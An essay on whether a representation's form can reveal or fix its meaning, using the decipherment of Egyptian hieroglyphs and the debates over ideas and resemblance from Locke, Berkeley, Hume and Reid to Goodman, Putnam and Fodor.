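# Can the form of an internal representation reveal what it means?

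## Form, meaning and the example of Egyptian hieroglyphs

A representation is a physical state or mark that stands for something, such as a word on a page, a pattern of firing in a brain or a list of numbers in a computer's memory. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that thinking consists of work on internal representations, and engineers talk about computers in much the same way. But anyone who looks inside a brain or a computer finds only the physical states, not what they mean. So it matters whether an observer could tell from the form of these states what they stand for, and whether their form could be what gives them meaning. "Hoping for hieroglyphics" is an apt phrase for the wish that form could reveal meaning, because for well over a thousand years people believed, mostly wrongly, that they could tell what Egyptian hieroglyphs meant from how they looked.

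### Some terms

Philosophers often call the representation itself the vehicle, to distinguish it from its content, which is what the representation is about or conveys. If someone writes "milk" on a shopping list, the vehicle is the pencil mark, and a typed note on a phone would be a different vehicle with the same content. Similarly, the content of a weather forecast may be that it will rain tomorrow, whether a newsreader speaks it or a map shows it. A referent is the thing in the world that a representation picks out, as the name "Paris" picks out the city. A representation can have content without having a referent. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that believing in Santa Claus and believing in Poseidon are different states of mind, although neither exists.

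Form, or syntax, is everything one can say about symbols and the rules for handling them without saying what the symbols mean. A clerk who knows no Hungarian can still alphabetize Hungarian index cards, using only their form.

A representation has derived meaning when its meaning comes from the people who use it. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them, in a shared language, to communicate about him. Original meaning is meaning that a representation would have without any such users. The usual candidate is a thought. When someone believes that the kettle is on, the belief seems to be about the kettle without anyone having to read it. Whether anything has original meaning is disputed, and Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that even mental representations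 have it. Hieroglyphs are an easier case because their meaning came from the people who wrote and read them.

### The goose and the son

The last dated hieroglyphic inscription, at the temple of Philae in southern Egypt, is from 394, and the last dated text in demotic, the cursive script of everyday business, is from 452. The scripts then fell out of use for a thousand years, and nobody passed on how to read the signs. Fournet (2022), in *Pourquoi seulement en 1822 ?*, puts this long disuse first among the obstacles to decipherment.

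The only ancient treatise on hieroglyphs to survive complete is the *Hieroglyphics of Horapollo*. According to Wildish's *Hieroglyphic Semantics in Late Antiquity* (2012), Horapollo taught in Alexandria in the last third of the fifth century, but other scholars date the book to the fourth. If the later date is right, he wrote after the last dated hieroglyphic inscription. He explains what almost two hundred hieroglyphs mean and why.

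Horapollo claims that the Egyptians wrote "son" by drawing a chenalopex, a kind of goose, because this bird is "excessively fond of its offspring". He says that when hunters are about to catch a family of them, both parents give themselves up so that the young can escape. His explanation connects the picture to a trait of the animal, and the trait to an idea. It uses no Egyptian word, so a Greek or a Florentine could follow it as well as an Egyptian.

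Horapollo was right about the meaning but wrong about the reason for it. Alexander Turner Cory, who translated him into English in 1840, confirmed in a footnote that the bird signifies a son and that, with a disc for the sun, it makes up the common royal title "Son of the Sun". Egyptian scribes wrote consonants and mostly left out vowels. They drew the bird to write "son" because the two words had the same consonants, which Egyptologists transcribe in plain type as sA. The bird was probably not a goose. Digital Epigraphy's *Tomb of Nebamun (TT 179)* catalogues a painted example of the sign with this sound value, from a tomb at Thebes, as a very realistic pintail duck.

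Scribes could also use the duck to write a word for hard ground, which has nothing to do with families but sounds similar to the Egyptian word for "son". If the duck meant "son" because of its devotion, we would expect its uses to concern sons, or at least families.

This is the rebus principle, familiar from children's puzzles. Fair Observer's *What Ancient Egyptian and Emoji Chain Texts Have in Common* gives an English example, in which a picture of a bee followed by a picture of a leaf makes "belief". Someone who spoke only French could recognise both pictures and still not work out the word. The sign's likeness to a duck does help it to mean "son", but only through a spoken word that a stranger could not learn from the picture.

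Other Greek interpreters shared Horapollo's approach. Wildish argues that they were interested almost entirely in what the signs meant, even though some of them knew that certain signs stood for sounds. The Neoplatonists, late followers of Plato, thought hieroglyphs were themselves instances of wisdom, whereas we would see them as records of speech. Wildish therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge Horapollo's treatise purely as Egyptology. That seems right as history, but later readers did use the treatise as a guide to the script, and it misled them.

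A manuscript of the treatise reached Florence in 1422, and Renaissance scholars came to regard hieroglyphs as a universal language of images. Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit who published *Oedipus Aegyptiacus* in Rome in the 1650s, translated inscriptions of a few signs into long sentences of esoteric doctrine. He also argued, correctly, that Coptic, the language of the Egyptian Christians, descended from ancient Egyptian. He worked out that the sign for water could stand for the sound m, since the Coptic word for water was *mu*. He had a valid method for that sign, but he thought the Egyptians began using signs for sounds late, and he kept guessing at the others.

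The picture theory still appeared in reference books in the nineteenth century. The entry *Hieroglyphics* in the 1810 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica states that the signs "do not only denote, but in some measure express, the things", with a lion for strength and a horse for liberty. The entry also covers Bishop William Warburton, who denied that priests had invented hieroglyphs to hide their wisdom, but the signs still work as pictures in its summary of his theory. For example, two hands, one holding a shield and the other a bow, stand for a battle.

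### What Champollion had besides the signs

Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered hieroglyphs, still believed in 1821 that none of the script was phonetic. He announced his first readings in September 1822, in the *Lettre à M. Dacier*.

The Egyptologist Polis writes in *Deux siècles après Champollion* that a decipherer needs a large body of texts in good copies to test a proposed reading. People have proposed many readings of the Phaistos disc, a clay disc from Crete, but can't check any of them because they lack such a body of texts. The copies have to be good because different birds in an inscription look much alike to an untrained eye. Napoleon's expedition to Egypt, and the collectors who followed it, supplied the texts for hieroglyphs.

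A decipherer also almost always needs a bilingual text. For hieroglyphs, French soldiers found one in 1799 while rebuilding a fort at Rosetta. It was a slab bearing a royal decree in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek, of which scholars could read only the Greek. Polis counts only one decipherment made without such a text, Michael Ventris's of Linear B in the mid-twentieth century, and the language in that case turned out to be an early form of Greek.

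Even with a bilingual text, Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist, could not properly read Egyptian hieroglyphs. He matched recurring groups of Egyptian signs with recurring phrases in the Greek, which gave him conjectural translations of about two hundred hieroglyphic words. But of the thirteen sound values he proposed for Egyptian signs, six were correct, and he believed that the Egyptians had spelled by sound only when they wrote foreign names. According to Polis, Young lacked the connection between the script and the language behind it.

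Scholars began to decipher hieroglyphs through royal names, which were useful because names sound roughly alike in different languages. Eighteenth-century scholars had noticed that some groups of signs stand inside an oval ring, now called a cartouche, and had guessed that these were the names of kings or gods. According to the Académie des Inscriptions et Belles-Lettres (2017), Champollion started with late rulers of foreign origin, such as Ptolemy and Cleopatra. He read the cartouche for Ptolemy on the Rosetta Stone as P-T-O-L-M-E-S. An obelisk from Philae has a Greek inscription that mentions both rulers, and he took one of its cartouches to be Cleopatra's. If his reading of the first name was right, the signs for l, o and p should recur in the second, fourth and fifth places of the other, and they did. The sign for e also fitted, though it was doubled in one name and single in the other.

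The names Ptolemy and Cleopatra were written with different signs for t, so Champollion had to assume that the Egyptians could write one sound with more than one sign. Although a sceptic could fairly have called this assumption ad hoc, Champollion then used the sign values he had obtained to read the names Alexander, Berenice, Caesar and Trajan in other cartouches, which would have been unlikely to work if his alphabet were wrong.

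Coptic took him further. The sign for r is a mouth, and the Coptic for mouth is *ro*, so the choice of sign was no accident. According to his biographer Hermine Hartleben, the breakthrough came with a ring that contained a sun disc, a sign he could not yet read, and then the sign for s twice over. The Coptic for sun is *re*. A name beginning with *re* and ending in a double s suggested Ramesses, which Champollion knew from an ancient history of Egypt, and the kings of that name lived long before any Greek ruled the country. So the Egyptians had used signs for sounds in their own names too. (He read the missing sign as m. It stands for the pair m and s, and the Prussian scholar Richard Lepsius explained signs of this sort in 1837.)

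By 1824 Champollion was describing hieroglyphs as a script at once figurative, symbolic and phonetic, sometimes within a single sentence and almost within a single word. Some signs do convey meaning through what they depict. In the word for "street", an example from Wildish, a drawing of a house follows the signs for the consonants, and the reader does not pronounce it. The old theory, though wrong about the system, was therefore right about some of the signs, but nobody could tell which ones until they could read the rest.

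The form of the signs did provide some evidence. In 1797, before anyone could read hieroglyphs, the Danish scholar Georg Zoëga had argued that there were too few distinct signs for each to stand for one word, and that the direction the figures face indicates the direction of reading. Both were good inferences about how the script works, but they would not have enabled him to work out what the duck sign meant.

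### Fixing meaning and revealing it

What fixes a symbol's meaning is different from what gives an observer evidence of that meaning. The duck meant "son" because of, at least roughly, the habits of the people who wrote and read Egyptian. Scholars discovered this with the help of the Rosetta Stone, a knowledge of Coptic and a fair amount of luck. If the soldiers had left the stone in the wall, the duck would still have meant "son", but we might never have found out.

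Whether form determines meaning is a separate question from whether form is evidence of meaning. Even if someone proved that form cannot determine meaning, perhaps because one pattern of marks would serve equally well for two different subjects, form might still be excellent evidence, since an observer may know enough about the circumstances to rule out one of the subjects. Nor would recovering the meanings of unknown symbols from their form, however accurately, show that the form gave them those meanings. The patterns might be traces of something else, such as how people had used the symbols.

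How much form reveals also depends on what the reader knows and whether a reading can be checked. The rings around royal names had been visible for centuries before they became useful to someone who knew Greek, Coptic and the names of the Ptolemies. Kircher had no way to check his translations. In 1866, Lepsius discovered a second decree in Egyptian and Greek, this one largely intact, which let Champollion's successors check their readings of the hieroglyphs directly against the Greek.

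What fixes the meaning of an internal representation is harder to explain. The Egyptians gave the duck hieroglyph its meaning, but if every symbol in a head also needed readers, those readers' thoughts would need readers too, and so on without end. Anyone who believes that thoughts have original meaning must therefore explain its source in some other way. Form is a tempting candidate because it seems to be in the head already and to need no reader.

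People have relied on four cues in form, sometimes as evidence of meaning and sometimes as its source. The first is likeness to the referent, which Horapollo's followers trusted and which has a place in the theory of ideas of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. The second is matching relations, a looser correspondence, as when a metro map connects its dots in the same order as the stations although no dot looks like a station. The third is the rules for using a symbol, which let a chess player tell a knight from a bishop even if both pieces are bottle tops. The fourth is statistics, meaning how often a symbol occurs and which symbols it occurs with. Codebreakers use statistics when they guess that the most common sign in an English cipher stands for e.

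## Ideas as likenesses, from Locke to Reid

Philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries mostly explained how a mind could represent the world in terms of ideas, and a natural proposal was that ideas resemble the things they stand for. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), accepted this for some ideas and rejected it for others. He used "idea" for whatever the mind perceives in itself or has immediately before it when it thinks, so the term covers both the cold someone feels on picking up a snowball and a later thought about snow. He held that people use words as signs of their ideas, which are in turn signs of things.

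### Words, ideas and things

The link between a word and an idea is arbitrary. In *Of Words*, the opening chapters of the third book of the *Essay*, Locke argues that if sounds had a natural connection with ideas, there would be only one human language. Even people who use the same word may have different ideas in mind. A child who has noticed only the colour of gold will call the same yellow in a peacock's tail "gold", while a better observer uses the word for something yellow, heavy and fusible. A listener who hears only the sound can't tell which of these ideas the speaker has.

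Locke thought we need ideas as well as words. In a passage that Hamid (2015) quotes in *Hume’s (Berkeleyan) Language of Representation*, he reasons that things themselves are not in the mind, so something else must be present to the understanding as a sign of them. But if ideas were as arbitrary as words, a mind that had only its ideas would have no way to work out what they meant.

Locke thought likeness solved the problem for some ideas. A snowball has qualities, his term for powers to produce ideas in us. Its primary qualities are solidity, extension (taking up space), shape, motion or rest, and number. A body keeps these whatever happens to it. If you divide a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, each piece still has a size and a shape. Locke claims that ideas of primary qualities resemble the qualities, so a circle is the same in the mind as in the body. Colours, tastes,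 sounds and warmth are secondary qualities. The body contains nothing like our ideas of them, only minute particles whose size, shape and motion give it the power to produce those ideas.

In several of his arguments, Locke asks why we treat some effects of a body differently from others. A fire that warms us at one distance hurts us when we go nearer. Nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, so why should we think the warmth is? Manna, a plant sap that people took as a laxative, tastes sweet and causes pain in the gut, yet we place only the sweetness in the manna. These examples make it harder to take a likeness for granted, but they don't rule one out, since a fire could in principle contain something like felt warmth and nothing like pain.

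Locke's better argument starts from the fact that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. If felt warmth depends on how fast the particles in our nerves are moving, then water whose particles move at a rate between those of the two hands will speed up the motion in one hand and slow it in the other. This explains both feelings, and nothing in the explanation resembles the feeling of heat. Locke adds that shape is different, since no object feels square to one hand and round to the other.

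### Likeness or regular causation

Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls Locke's chapter the history of philosophy's most influential and heavily discussed treatment of the distinction between primary and secondary qualities, and adds that readers have understood it differently. They disagree, for example, about whether Locke had a resemblance theory of representation at all.

Locke holds that the sensation of white is a sign of something in snow, although it is not like anything in snow. He says that most ideas of sensation are no more like things outside us than names are like the ideas they stand for. The sensation seems to be connected to the quality because the quality regularly causes it. Ott (2006), in *Hume on Meaning*, cites a passage in which Locke says that ideas serve as marks for distinguishing things, whether they are "only constant Effects, or else exact Resemblances"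 of something in the things. Ott takes a Lockean sign to be a symptom, from which one can infer something one does not observe. For example, a rash can be a sign of measles without looking like the virus.

Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, also separates Locke from the resemblance view. He discusses Locke under covariance, the regular occurrence of one thing along with another, and places two of Locke's successors, George Berkeley and David Hume, under similarity. These are two of the only four proposals he finds about what representation consists in. He illustrates covariance with a structure in a frog's brain that becomes active when something moves in front of the frog. Researchers call it a motion detector because of that regularity, and its activity need not look like motion.

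This classification suits the ideas of white and sweet, but it does not explain why Locke insisted that ideas of shape and motion are resemblances. Perhaps causation fixes which quality an idea stands for, while likeness reveals the nature of that quality. Regular causation would make the idea of roundness a sign of roundness, just as it makes the idea of white a sign of whatever produces it in snow, and the likeness would show us what roundness is. Locke writes that primary qualities, when they are large enough for us to detect, give us "an idea of the thing as it is in itself", and he claims nothing of the kind for colours. He did not separate the two questions himself, but this reading seems more plausible than supposing that he had two unrelated theories of representation.

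However, the case for reading Locke's signs as symptoms is not secure. Ott had defended this reading at length in an earlier book. *Locke's Philosophy of Language*, a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says one can question his assumption that Locke means the same thing by "sign" whether he is talking about words or ideas. Its main objection is that the argument commits Locke to an especially bad theory of perception, on which nobody ever perceives anything outside their own mind.

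Locke relied on learned connections even for shape. William Molyneux had asked him in a letter whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could say which was which by sight alone if he gained his sight. Molyneux thought not, because the man had yet to learn how the things he had felt would look, and Locke agreed. Locke also held that a globe first gives the eye the idea of a flat circle with varied shading, which we learn by habit to take for a round body, so that first idea does not have the globe's shape. And if the look and the feel of a cube both resembled the cube, we might expect the man to notice that they resembled each other. Locke could reply that people overlook likenesses, and he claimed only that the man could not tell with certainty at first sight. But then the likeness is not much use as evidence to someone who has not already experienced both the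 look and the feel.

### The general triangle

A single idea must also be able to stand for many things. According to Locke, the word "triangle" is general because it stands for a general idea, which the mind makes by leaving out whatever distinguishes one triangle from another. He admitted that this takes some skill, because the triangle in the idea must have no particular kind of angle and be neither equilateral, isosceles, nor scalene (with three unequal sides), "but all and none of these at once".

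It is hard to see how a likeness could do this, because the sides of a drawn triangle are either equal or unequal. Choosing one drawing as typical would not help. A drawing of an equilateral triangle looks much more like some triangles than others, but the word "triangle" applies equally to all of them.

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), quotes the description and asks readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, since he could not find one in his. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a man's upper half joined to the body of a horse, but any man he imagined had to have some particular colour and height. He also thought it absurd that two children should have to combine inconsistent ideas before they could chat about their sugar-plums and rattles.

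Berkeley's alternative starts with a geometer who draws a black line an inch long and shows how to cut it in half. The line is particular, but it stands for all lines because nothing in the demonstration depends on its being black or an inch long. Someone may also prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while thinking of a right-angled triangle with two equal sides. The proof uses neither the right angle nor the equal sides, so it holds for triangles that have neither. Berkeley concludes that an idea is general because of its relation to the particular things it represents, not because of what it is like in itself.

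This makes it much harder to read the content of an idea from its form. The same mental picture could stand for one right-angled triangle, all right-angled triangles or all triangles. To know which, an observer would also have to see what the thinker then did with the picture.

Berkeley's attack succeeds against general pictures, but it does not show that every representation has to be as definite as a picture. He himself points out that defining a triangle as a flat surface bounded by three straight lines leaves open its size, colour and angles. If Locke's general ideas were more like definitions, they could leave out the angles without contradiction, but they would not represent triangles by likeness, since a definition does not have three sides. The two men may also have agreed more than Berkeley thought. In one passage, Locke uses the whiteness of milk, chalk and snow as his example of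 abstraction. Lovatti observes that this passage, read in isolation, suggests that abstract ideas are just particular ideas used as representatives. And Berkeley allowed that one can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its angles.

### Berkeley on what an idea can be like

Berkeley also denied that ideas can resemble bodies outside the mind. "An idea can be like nothing but an idea," he wrote, and a colour or figure can be like nothing but another colour or figure. He argued that if we can perceive the things our ideas supposedly copy, then those things are ideas too, since ideas are all we ever perceive. If we can't perceive them, he thought, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something nobody can touch.

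Locke need not have accepted the first half of this. He could say that we perceive bodies by means of ideas without the bodies themselves being ideas. The second half is persuasive about colour, where Locke had already denied the likeness, but less so about shape and number. The line on a hospital chart can share a pattern with a patient's temperature, rising and falling with it, even though we see the line and feel the heat.

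The objection is stronger if we take it to be about evidence. We can check a portrait by looking at the sitter, but we can't look at a body apart from the ideas it gives us. Locke came close to saying this. He observes that when the sun whitens wax, we can compare the two and see that the whiteness in the wax is not like anything in the sun. We can't compare an idea with the quality that produced it, so we never discover that they differ and tend to assume that they are alike. Locke used this to explain a common mistake about colour and warmth, but Berkeley could fairly ask how he knew that we don't make the same mistake about shape.

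Berkeley also disputed the claim that shape, unlike heat, always seems the same. He argued that a thing's shape looks different to the same eye from different places, so if the example of the two hands in the water proves that heat is only in the mind, the same reasoning should prove that shape is too. But he conceded that this argument mainly proves that our senses do not tell us which extension is the true one, rather than that outward objects have no extension. To show that they have none, he relied on his other arguments, including the one about likeness.

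Cummins thinks that a thinker's inability to see the similarity between mental representations and the world is at most a problem about knowledge. Mental representations could still represent the world because they are similar to it. That seems right, so Berkeley's principle is a stronger objection to using likeness to find out what a representation means than to the claim that likeness gives it that meaning. Even then, the objection applies to the thinker's own attempts to find out. Someone else might be able to compare a person's brain with the objects around that person. Berkeley would have answered that the brain and the objects were also only ideas, but few people who look for representations in brains share his view that there is no matter.

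Berkeley still gave likeness a role within the mind. According to Hamid, he thought that images in the imagination signify the sensations they resemble, whereas words signify by suggestion, which does not require likeness. Scholars dispute how far he held a resemblance theory, and Dávid Bartha has a chapter on the question in a volume edited by Fasko and West. Likeness could not explain how we think about minds, because Berkeley held that ideas are passive and minds are active, so no idea could resemble a mind. Since we plainly understand the word "soul", he allowed that we have some "notion" of the soul, though not an idea of it.

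### Hume's copies

David Hume's theory avoids the problem of comparing ideas with bodies, because both the copy and the original are in the mind. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided the mind's contents into impressions, which include sensations and emotions as we first have them, and ideas, which are their fainter counterparts in memory and thought. His copy principle holds that every simple idea derives from a simple impression and resembles it. The smell of coffee and the memory of that smell, for example, would differ only in how vivid they are. As evidence for this principle, Hume observed that simple ideas and impressions regularly come in matching pairs, and that the impression always comes first.

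Hume then used it to test philosophical terms. Ott quotes his advice that if we suspect a term has no idea attached to it, we should ask which impression the supposed idea came from. Hume found no impression that contained power, meaning whatever in a cause makes its effect happen, and inferred that we have no idea of it.

Hamid separates two claims in the copy principle, that impressions cause ideas and that ideas resemble impressions. Hume's argument about power seems to need only the resemblance, because he looks for an impression like the supposed idea and finds none. But if resemblance alone determined what an idea represents, an idea of Castor winning a boxing match would equally represent his twin Pollux winning it, and Hume should not want to say that. If the idea comes from seeing Castor fight, that origin can settle which twin it is about, even though its appearance can't. Bobro,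 in *Hume's Image Problem*, recalls a later, more general complaint from Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both noted that one image can resemble different things.

Scholars disagree about which relation makes one thing represent another in Hume's theory, partly because he also said that some things represent without obviously being copies. He wrote that an impression can represent extension, although he thought that sense impressions arise from unknown causes and that we can't establish what they resemble outside the mind. His view of general ideas, which follows Berkeley's, creates a further difficulty. In Hamid's example, my idea of a particular strawberry may also serve as a general idea of redness, without any change in the image.

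According to Hamid, Don Garrett answers that one thing represents another when, through its effects on the mind, it plays a significant part of the other's causal or functional role. Karl Schafer still explains an idea's qualities by copying, but uses causal role to explain how the idea relates to other ideas. David Landy thinks the copy principle is only a causal claim, and that Hume also needs a separate principle that a perception is of whatever it is a copy of. Hamid himself thinks that whenever one thing is a sign of another, this is because it calls the other to mind, and that copying is an especially important case.

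Each proposal has a drawback. If ideas can represent without copying, as Garrett's view allows, Hume can't infer that we have no idea of power just because we have no impression of it. As Hamid points out, some idea might represent power in another way. But if ideas represent only by copying, it is hard to explain the general use of the strawberry idea. Schafer's compromise avoids the worst of both problems, but he sets aside the question of how impressions represent. Hamid's view covers the most cases, but being called to mind is a weak requirement, and on this view the argument about power rests mainly on the copy principle.

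On any of these readings, an idea's form matters less in Hume's theory than his talk of copies suggests. Whether an idea copies a given impression depends on the idea's history, and two images that look exactly alike could have come from different originals. Hume wrote that an idea's reference to an object is external to it, "of which in itself it bears no mark or character".

### Reid on the feeling of hardness

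The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it was a mistake to look for likenesses at all. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he considers someone who presses a hand against a table and feels that it is hard. The table's hardness consists in its parts holding firmly together, and Reid could find nothing like that in the sensation in the hand. He thought people rarely notice the difference because they pay attention to the table and hardly any to the feeling.

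Locke had already said that God could attach ideas to motions they did not resemble, as God attached pain to the motion of a piece of steel through flesh. But Locke said this about colours and smells, while Reid's example was hardness, which Reid counted as a primary quality. A follower of Locke might call hardness a convenient choice, because Locke thought that we call things hard or soft only in relation to our own bodies. Reid also made the same claim about extension, figure and motion, which were on Locke's list of primary qualities.

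In Reid's view, a sensation suggests a quality much as a word suggests its meaning to someone who knows the language. In a passage Hamid quotes, Reid says that what we call natural causes would be better called natural signs. As far as we know, nature has only established a constant conjunction between the sign and what it signifies, and given people a disposition to notice such connections and rely on them. We learn from experience that smoke goes with fire, but Reid thought we don't have to learn what the sensation of hardness signifies. We are made so that having the sensation gives us both the thought of something hard and the belief that it is there.

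This lets Reid accept that sensations are not like bodies without concluding, as Berkeley did, that there are no bodies. It also fits the fact that people can easily feel that an object is hard the first time they touch it. But if asked why this feeling suggests hardness rather than, say, the smell of a rose, Reid can only answer that our minds work that way. His account also assumes that a person can already think of hardness once the sensation prompts the thought, so it does not explain what makes the thought a thought about hardness.

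## Why looking like a thing is not enough to mean it

Locke could not directly compare an idea with the thing it stood for. Anyone can compare a portrait with its sitter, so twentieth-century philosophers often used pictures to test whether likeness is enough to make one thing stand for another. If it is ever enough, it should be enough for a portrait. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that likeness is not enough even for a portrait.

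### The Duke and his portrait

A portrait of the Duke of Wellington depicts the Duke. The two resemble each other, but the Duke does not depict the portrait. Resemblance is symmetric, unlike representation. It is also reflexive, which means that everything resembles itself. Nothing is more like Aristotle than Aristotle, but he was not a picture of himself. Blumson (2014), in *Resemblance and Representation*, accepts both of these arguments from Goodman but still thinks that pictures represent by resemblance.

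Blumson points out that it does not help to count only some kinds of likeness, such as likeness in outline. If the portrait has the same outline as the Duke, then the Duke has the same outline as the portrait, and everything has the same outline as itself.

People's judgments of likeness can be lopsided. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people tend to rate North Korea as more like China than China is like North Korea. But North Korea does not represent China, so even a lopsided likeness isn't enough to make one thing represent another.

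Something can resemble a thing and refer to it without being a picture of it. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1970) describes a page of print that begins with the words "the final seven words on this page" and ends with the same seven words. The opening phrase refers to the closing phrase and looks just like it, but is not a picture of it. The opening phrase would refer to the last seven words on the page whatever they were, so the likeness is an accident.

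These arguments show that likeness is not sufficient for representation. Two other cases suggest that it is not necessary either. Goodman observes that people easily grade pictures of unicorns as more or less realistic, although there are no unicorns for the pictures to resemble. Cummins gives the example of the followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus, who imagined the motions of the planets so differently that at most one side can have had anything like the real motions in mind. The two sides disagreed about the planets, and one was wrong. But if a thought is about whatever it most resembles, at least one side was not thinking about the planets at all, so there was no disagreement. A theory of representation has to allow for error, which is hard if a picture is tied to its subject only by how well it matches.

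### Alike in what respect?

Goodman also thought that likeness is almost empty until someone says in what respect two things are alike. He argued for this by counting shared properties. Suppose that belonging to any class of things, however odd, counts as a property. In a universe that contains only a cup, a spoon and a moth, the cup and the spoon share two properties, since both belong to the class of those two things and to the class of all three. Each of the other pairs also shares two. In a universe of n things, a class that contains two given things may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, no pair is more alike than any other.

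The obvious reply is that most of these classes do not correspond to real properties. Blumson describes a sparse conception of properties, in which science discovers what properties there are. Being a cup or being a moth would presumably not be among them. This conception avoids the arithmetic, but makes it harder to say what a painting has in common with its subject, since most paintings are flat and rectangular and most of the things they depict are neither.

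Goodman argues that giving more weight to important properties doesn't settle which things are similar, because importance depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may sort the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Suppose there are three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look the same, but a thirsty person had better group the water with the red liquid. And once we say which respect we mean, we no longer need the word "similar", because saying that two bags are similar in weighing twenty kilos is just saying that both weigh twenty kilos.

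Goodman concluded that similarity, as philosophers use it, tends either to vanish under analysis or to need explaining by the very thing it was supposed to explain. This seems too harsh on similarity in general, because a notion can depend on context and still be clear within each context. In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner defend its use in their field by arguing that the process of comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people find them alike. But on their account too, the respects depend partly on what someone does with the two things, and this is the part of Goodman's argument that matters for representation. A square of carpet in a shop is like the carpet on offer in colour and like a doormat in size. Customers know that the colour counts and the size doesn't, but they know this from understanding what samples are for and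 could not learn it from the square itself.

### Churchill in the sand

Suppose resemblance is judged only by how a line looks. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam imagines an ant crawling over a patch of sand and, by chance, leaving a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and did not mean to draw anything. Putnam thinks most people would say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill. We can see the line as a picture of him, but it is not in itself a representation of anything.

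The example shows that a good likeness can fail to represent. It does not show why, because the ant has neither a causal connection with Churchill nor an intention to draw him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, Putnam's argument relies on a causal constraint, which says that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. One could agree with Putnam about the ant but think that the likeness fails to represent Churchill because the ant did not intend to draw him.

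Likeness can still be good evidence in a case like this. A walker who came across the line would reasonably infer that somebody had drawn Churchill, because ants hardly ever leave tracks that look like a person.

Even when someone intended a drawing as a picture, its look may not settle what it shows. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. The picture might have looked the same if the man had been sliding downhill in that position. We see him as climbing, and usually don't notice the other possibility. An artist could add an arrow, but viewers would have to know how to read it. A film would resolve the ambiguity by showing which way the man was moving. With the still picture, viewers draw on what they already know about how old men with sticks usually move.

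Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking uses a medium with a grammar, raised a problem that applies to images whether they are still or moving. Suppose someone tries to think that John is fat by picturing him with a bulging stomach. The image must also give John some height, so it fits the thought that he is tall just as well as the thought that he is fat. It fits thoughts about any clothes and posture it shows, too. The sentence "John is fat" can express just one of these thoughts because it can leave out his height, clothes and posture.

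An image cannot express "not" by itself. A photograph of an empty kitchen equally resembles a kitchen without a cat and a kitchen without a piano. A sign with a red bar across a cigarette does express "not", but only to people who know that the bar is not part of the scene.

Fodor's argument convincingly shows that images alone could not do everything thoughts do, since people can think that John is fat without thinking that he is tall, and can think that there is no cat in the kitchen. Images could still have content, though. A street map isn't a claim about one particular fact either, but a visitor can still learn from it how to get to the station.

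Berkeley's difficulty with the general triangle comes from the same lack of selectivity. Cummins considers a partial answer, based on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's point that images can leave some things unspecified. You can picture your car without picturing its licence plate number, so the image fits any car that differs from yours only in its plate. This is of limited help with images, and Cummins thinks it doesn't help at all if the representation is a physical thing in the brain, because a physical thing cannot leave properties such as its exact shape unspecified. He adds that nothing physical could resemble all vegetables and only vegetables, since anything that resembled them would also resemble countless other things.

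### The viewer inside

If mental representations are physical and represent things by sharing their properties, the brain must have those properties. Cummins notes that no red sphere appears in his brain when he looks at a red ball, and he raises the same problem for furry tabby cats.

Cummins argues that even a rough likeness depends on a viewer. A cartoon of Sylvester the cat is not furry and doesn't chase birds, but a defender could say it is still more like a cat than like a canary. Cummins answers that it mainly looks more like a cat to us. The likeness depends on how our eyes and minds respond to the ink, so it needs someone who can see the cartoon and knows what cats look like. This is not a problem for cartoons, because people look at them, but a mental picture would need a viewer inside the head to see that it is like a cat. If another picture explained how that viewer recognizes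 cats, the regress of readers would start again, with pictures in place of hieroglyphs.

The regress affects only theories that require someone to look at the inner picture. A computer program can find the length of a line in a stored image by counting the dark cells in a row, without seeing anything. If simple processes like this use an inner picture, and none of them needs to understand the whole, no second viewer is needed. But then the explanation no longer relies on likeness as a viewer perceives it, and a defender of inner pictures has to say what the processes do and whether the picture's form affects what they do.

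### Likeness with an intention behind it

The best theories of depiction treat likeness as one factor among others. Blumson first considers the proposal that a picture represents its subject because it resembles it. This excludes Goodman's seven words, which refer to the end of the page, but not because they look like it. It also excludes words such as "woof", which sounds like a dog's bark but now stands for one by convention. Blumson thinks the proposal is true but uninformative, because it does not explain how the likeness contributes to the representation.

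His explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what speakers mean. Roughly, someone means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on her hearers, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Speakers usually rely on a convention to make the intention recognisable, while someone who draws a picture relies on likeness. For example, a tourist who can't speak the local language may sketch a bed for a hotel clerk. The clerk can tell what the tourist wants because the sketch looks like a bed and the tourist evidently drew it for a reason.

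This theory explains the earlier examples well. The Duke does not depict his portrait, because nobody is using him to bring the portrait to mind. The ant did not depict Churchill, because it had no intentions about him. Wittgenstein's old man is climbing if that is what the artist meant viewers to see. The artist's purpose also determines which respects of resemblance count.

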